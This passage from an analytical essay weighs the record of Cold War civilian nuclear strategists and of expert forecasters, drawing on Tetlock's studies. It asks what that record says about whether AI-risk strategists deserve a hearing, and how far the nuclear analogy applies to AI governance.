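| Schelling on surprise attack, 1958–60 | When can fear start a war? | Mostly logic | Any reader | Useful for arms control |
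| Kahn, 1960 | How fast would a country recover from nuclear war? | No comparable war | Nobody | Unsupported figures |
| Schelling on Berlin, 1961 | How would Soviet leaders respond to limited nuclear strikes? | Almost none | Nobody, short of war | Never tried |
| McNamara's analysts, 1961–64 | How many missiles were enough? | Good on damage, none on what deters | The services and White House staff | Fewer missiles, much the same war plan |
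| Supporters of gradual bombing, 1964–65 | Would bombing make Hanoi give up the South? | War games and intelligence estimates | Officials, from the same evidence | Failed |

### Where the outsiders did well and badly

Outsiders should do best on narrow technical questions for which they have good data. The air-base study fits this pattern well, since Wohlstetter's team compared a handful of basing systems using the Air Force's own plans. The Geneva experts had an equally narrow question but very little data on the hardest part, and they set the detection threshold too low.

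Brodie is a clear exception. He was wrong about technical matters, such as how heavy and scarce atomic bombs would remain, but right that retaliation could deter an attack. Schelling had hardly any data when he explained how fear could start a war. Paxson had a narrow question and detailed cost estimates, but the Air Force was probably right to reject his bomber because his calculation left out the lives of the crews.

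The better work also had readers who could find its mistakes and had a reason to look for them. Air Force officers spent months searching for errors in the air-base study, and readers could work through Schelling's model for themselves. Nobody could check Kahn's recovery times, because he never explained where they came from. But checking helps only if officials act on the results. The government bombed North Vietnam even though war games and intelligence estimates had both suggested that Hanoi would not give in.

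The outsiders did much worse when they had to judge an opponent's intentions and political will. Von Neumann expected a Soviet war that never came, and the supporters of gradual bombing underestimated how much Hanoi would endure. The missile gap fits only partly, because most of the forecasters were government intelligence analysts. Some outsiders also judged opponents well. Blackett saw that the small Soviet missile force made sense if its purpose was retaliation, and RAND's first interviewers in Vietnam recognized that the Viet Cong believed in their cause. Blackett and the interviewers started from what the opponent had built or said, whereas Schelling's Berlin memo reasoned from how a rational opponent ought to respond.

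The strategists also came late to guerrilla war, even though it was much more likely than nuclear war. The political scientist Richard Betts writes in *Should Strategic Studies Survive?* (1997) that the field's early weakness was "the overwhelming attention given to the least likely type of war." But he adds that most theories of how to fight guerrillas came from practitioners, including veterans of the French and British colonial wars, so experience did not guarantee success in Vietnam either.

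These patterns are only a rough guide. There are eleven cases, some involving the same people, and it is easier to call a question "bounded" after someone has answered it correctly.

### Selection and the missing counterfactual

People remember Wohlstetter and Schelling partly because their work succeeded. Suppose that outsiders made 200 proposals, of which 20 were good, and that historians remember 15 of the good ones and only five of the bad ones. The remembered record is 75% good, although only 10% of the proposals were. Notoriety biases the record in the other direction. Kahn's table and the bombing of North Vietnam are famous because so many people objected to them. Advice that was mediocre, secret and ignored is the most likely to be forgotten.

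A success rate of 10% might still justify hearing everyone. Suppose reviewing each of 200 proposals uses 1 unit of resources, and each of the 20 good ones brings a benefit of 50. Officials then use 200 units and gain 1,000. But if they also adopt nine of the 180 bad proposals by mistake, and each does 100 units of damage, they end up 100 units worse off than if they had listened to nobody. If they adopt only two, they end up 600 better off. The case for hearing outsiders therefore depends heavily on how well officials can reject bad advice.

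The surviving record may also be unfair to the professionals, because other officers may have had equally good ideas and kept quiet. Betts partly supports LeMay's complaint that officers could not join the public debate, noting that most who challenge their own service wait until they retire. Andrew Krepinevich, an Army officer who sharply criticized the Army's methods in Vietnam, finished his career as a lieutenant colonel. Perry Smith, who wrote an unflattering history of Air Force planning, became a general, but he had a patron to protect him.

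Nobody knows what would have happened without the civilian strategists. The absence of nuclear war is weak evidence that they helped. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of getting through the Cold War without a nuclear war was 80% if their ideas made the world safer and 70% if their ideas made no difference. Someone who began evenly divided between these possibilities should, after seeing that no nuclear war occurred, raise the probability that the ideas helped from 50% to only 53%. The world could also have avoided nuclear war through luck, or because officials ignored the worst advice, such as von Neumann's.

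Smaller questions, such as how RAND affected the Air Force's basing plans, are easier to answer. The Air Force was already changing some of those plans, so historians can reasonably guess that RAND sped up the change by a few years. But this is one episode in the history of one technology, and people cite nuclear strategy as a precedent because civilians were so prominent in it.

### How good were the professionals?

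Outsiders do not need an excellent record to deserve a hearing if the professionals' record is not much better than theirs. The best-known evidence on expert forecasting comes from the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who began collecting political predictions in the mid-1980s and published the results in 2005. *Forecasting Tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) reports about 29,000 predictions from 284 experts. The questions covered subjects such as the stability of multi-ethnic states, economic growth in emerging markets and the risk of war between countries. Tetlock asked for probabilities, which let him score the answers.

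The average expert did only slightly better than random guessing, and slightly worse than a simple rule that predicted more of the same, according to Cato Unbound's *About this Issue*. The experts were also far too confident. Tetlock told Knowledge at Wharton that events they gave a 90% chance happened only about 70% of the time.

The Brier score, a standard measure of forecasting accuracy, shows how costly this overconfidence is. It is the square of the difference between the forecast and the outcome, with 1 for an event that happens and 0 for one that does not, so lower scores are better. A forecast of 90% scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it does not. If such events happen 70% of the time, the average score is:

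0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81 = 0.25

A person who answers "50%" to every question also scores 0.25. The expert knows more than that person but loses the whole advantage by being overconfident. If the expert had said 70%, the expert's average score would have been 0.21.

In Tetlock's study, specialists had no advantage over people forecasting outside their own field, as Moore, Swift and colleagues (2017) note in *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition*. This seriously weakens the case for excluding outsiders because they lack the right career. But the "dilettantes" who matched the specialists were also sophisticated professionals, and CXO Advisory, an investment research site, reports that the experts did beat university undergraduates. The study therefore supports listening to serious people from other fields, but it does not show that anyone's guess is as good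 as an expert's.

Tetlock's results probably make experts look worse than they are. The economist Bryan Caplan objected on Econlib (2005) that Tetlock had deliberately chosen difficult and controversial questions. The experts would have scored better if he had included easy ones. They also had no training in probability, no reward for accuracy and little feedback. Tetlock studied political experts, not generals, so his results are not direct evidence about men like LeMay or White.

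Later work showed that people can forecast much better under good conditions. From 2011 an American intelligence research agency ran a tournament in which five teams predicted events such as changes of leadership and clashes in the East China Sea. Tetlock's team won, and he and his colleagues report that its best method was on the right side of 50% in 86.2% of daily forecasts. Moore and colleagues analyzed almost 500,000 of the team's forecasts and found that its forecasters were overconfident by only about three percentage points. About an hour of training halved overconfidence over the following year.

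The team had recruited many of its forecasters through alumni associations, science blogs and word of mouth, so outsiders can forecast well. But these forecasters answered precise questions, could revise their answers as news came in, and learned how accurate they had been. Neither Kahn nor Hendrycks could get that kind of feedback on nuclear war or superintelligence.

Tetlock also distinguished two styles of thinking. "Hedgehogs" apply one big idea to everything, while "foxes" draw on many smaller ones and change their minds more readily. Foxes did better, according to Collins in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, but Tetlock says the media prefer hedgehogs because they sound sure of themselves. This makes the selection problem worse, since the strategists who became famous may have been worse forecasters than their forgotten colleagues. The hedgehogs' weaker record is also a warning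 about the AI-risk community, which organizes much of its thinking around a single danger.

In the same interview, Tetlock says political experts are poor at forecasting but "very good at posing insightful questions, imagining possible futures and sketching options." This counts in the outsiders' favor, because it describes the nuclear civilians quite well. Wohlstetter's most valuable contribution was to ask what would be left of a bomber force after an attack, which was a good question regardless of how many missiles the Soviet Union built.

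### Bull on the strategists and their critics

By 1968 the civilian strategists had become a distinct profession, and critics were attacking their methods, usefulness and integrity. Hedley Bull, an Australian scholar of international relations, assessed these attacks in *Strategic Studies and Its Critics* (1968). He thought some were too scurrilous to deserve a reply, while others raised "issues of real importance." He also separated complaints about particular strategists or techniques from complaints about the whole field. For example, Green's criticism of Kahn's numbers could be correct without discrediting the air-base study.

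Bull thought the strategists would always be controversial for a deeper reason. They study what a state should do with its military force, and many people reject that question, whereas patients and doctors mostly agree on what medicine is for. He therefore expected no general agreement about the "worth and utility of students of strategy" (quoted in Betts).

Strategy for AI has the same difficulty. A clever plan for managing the race to build superintelligence will not impress people who think that no government or company should build it, and people who think superintelligence is a fantasy will see no need for the plan. Officials therefore can't wait for everyone to agree on who the experts are, as they more or less can with doctors. This disagreement makes it hard to justify deferring to any one group, but it also makes controversy alone a poor reason to exclude the AI-risk strategists.

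### Is AI enough like nuclear weapons?

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that look to nuclear history for lessons about AI. These works cover the early years of a new technology, international security, international institutions, and domestic safety rules.

Hatz argues that the comparison can be useful even where the technologies differ, because it supplies concepts such as deterrence, offers warnings about failed policies, and makes ambitious proposals easier to discuss. Toby Ord, one of the writers in the review, points out that Soviet spies penetrated the Manhattan Project despite its strict security. He concludes that a leading AI developer should not postpone safety research until just before it builds a very powerful system, because rivals would be close behind and it would have little time. This lesson applies even if AI does not resemble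 a bomb, because it depends on how well organizations keep secrets.

But the review probably makes the analogy look more useful than it is. Hatz included only works that drew on nuclear history for insights about AI and made recommendations, so works that found nothing useful in that history were less likely to qualify. And making bold proposals easier to discuss helps only if some of them are good. MAIM got attention partly because of its Cold War vocabulary, and many deterrence specialists thought it was dangerous.

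The political scientist Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, an analyst at Georgetown University, reject the analogy as a basis for policy. In *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025), they give three reasons:

- AI is a general-purpose technology, useful in almost every industry, while the most important political use of nuclear technology is a weapon.
- AI has no ingredient as easy to control as plutonium or enriched uranium. Advanced chips come closest, but smugglers have moved them to China in large numbers, and better algorithms can partly make up for a shortage.
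- A country either has a nuclear weapon or does not, and even a crude one changes its position in the world. The value of AI rises gradually with its performance.

The point about chips is good but easy to overstate. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, dominates production of the most advanced chips and relies on machines from one Dutch company, ASML. Several writers in Hatz's review think this concentration gives governments real leverage. Horowitz and Kahn accept that export controls can delay competitors but expect them to catch up. Mauricio Baker argues that inspectors could verify an AI agreement about as well as past nuclear ones if they focused on chips and governments prepared the methods early.

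Horowitz and Kahn acknowledge an important exception to the claim about gradual value. Superintelligence, which they call an "ambiguous and unproven concept," might give its creator a lasting advantage. METR's finding that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled in speed makes this possibility harder to dismiss, although it does not show that the advantage would last.

They recommend building on existing bodies, such as the US Food and Drug Administration and the International Civil Aviation Organization, instead of creating an international agency modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. This is sensible for medical software or aircraft, but less convincing for a project to build superintelligence, which would not clearly fall under any of these bodies.

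All three objections concern the technology and the policies that suit it. If chips are harder to control than uranium, a treaty modeled on nuclear nonproliferation may fail, but someone who has studied chips for ten years is still worth consulting about the treaty. Horowitz and Kahn are themselves civilians advising governments on a new technology. Their argument is therefore a strong reason to reject some AI-risk strategists' proposals, but only a weak one for ignoring the strategists.

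### Differences that affect who deserves a hearing

Other differences between the two periods bear directly on the experts, because they affect what outsiders can know and whether anyone can correct them.

Lack of access to secrets weakens the AI-risk strategists' case most. Wohlstetter's team worked from the Air Force's secret plans, while most AI-risk strategists work from public information. They usually cannot see what intelligence agencies know about Chinese AI projects or what companies know about their unreleased models. Even METR, which worked inside Anthropic, could not publish most of its best evidence. An outsider judging how close a rival is to superintelligence may be as poorly informed as Raymond Aron was when he repeated a false rumor about the number of American bomber bases.

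Outsiders do have one advantage over their predecessors. Horowitz and Kahn point out that many advanced AI models are at least partly open, so anyone with enough skill can download, study and modify them. Independent scholars in 1955 had no such access to the B-47 bomber. AI researchers can check some technical claims without permission from a government or a company, although this doesn't reveal much about the most advanced private models.

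AI capabilities are also harder to observe than missiles. The belief in a missile gap ended when American intelligence got better information about what the Soviet Union had deployed, which was possible because missile launchers are large and stay in one place. An AI model is software, and two data centers that look identical from above may be doing very different work. Forecasters who overestimate a rival's AI could therefore go uncorrected for longer than those who overestimated Soviet missiles. Intelligence agencies face the same problem, so it is more a reason to avoid deferring to anyone's estimates than a reason to ignore outsiders.

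The number of private developers changes who counts as an insider. In the 1950s the Air Force owned the bombers, had the operational data and made the plans. Today the people who know most about advanced AI work for companies, while national security officials may know little about how the systems work. AI-risk strategists who understand machine learning can help fill that gap, which is probably the strongest point in their favor. But their models of competition often involve two governments, as the early nuclear models did. A company can move faster than its government, hide work from it or lobby against it. Economists and people who have regulated large firms may understand this behavior better than deterrence theorists or AI researchers.

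Because AI has so many uses, the relevant knowledge is also spread among many more people. Wohlstetter could learn most of what he needed to know about bomber bases in three years, but nobody could learn in that time how AI will affect hospitals, banks, armies and elections. A machine-learning researcher who worries about losing control of AI may deserve to be heard on that danger while knowing very little about its other effects. AI-risk strategists therefore have standing on only some questions about AI, and many other outsiders have standing too.

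Finally, AI changes much faster than bombers did. When Wohlstetter's team finished its report in 1954, the Air Force still expected the B-47s it covered to be its main bombers in 1956, so the findings still applied after years of careful work. A study of AI that took as long might describe systems that nobody used anymore. Hatz sees the same problem with historical comparisons, because the most relevant one may change before researchers finish studying it. Outsiders today will therefore have to give advice after much less checking than the air-base study received, which makes them less reliable. But fast change doesn't make officials any better informed, because their experience of AI goes out of date just as quickly.
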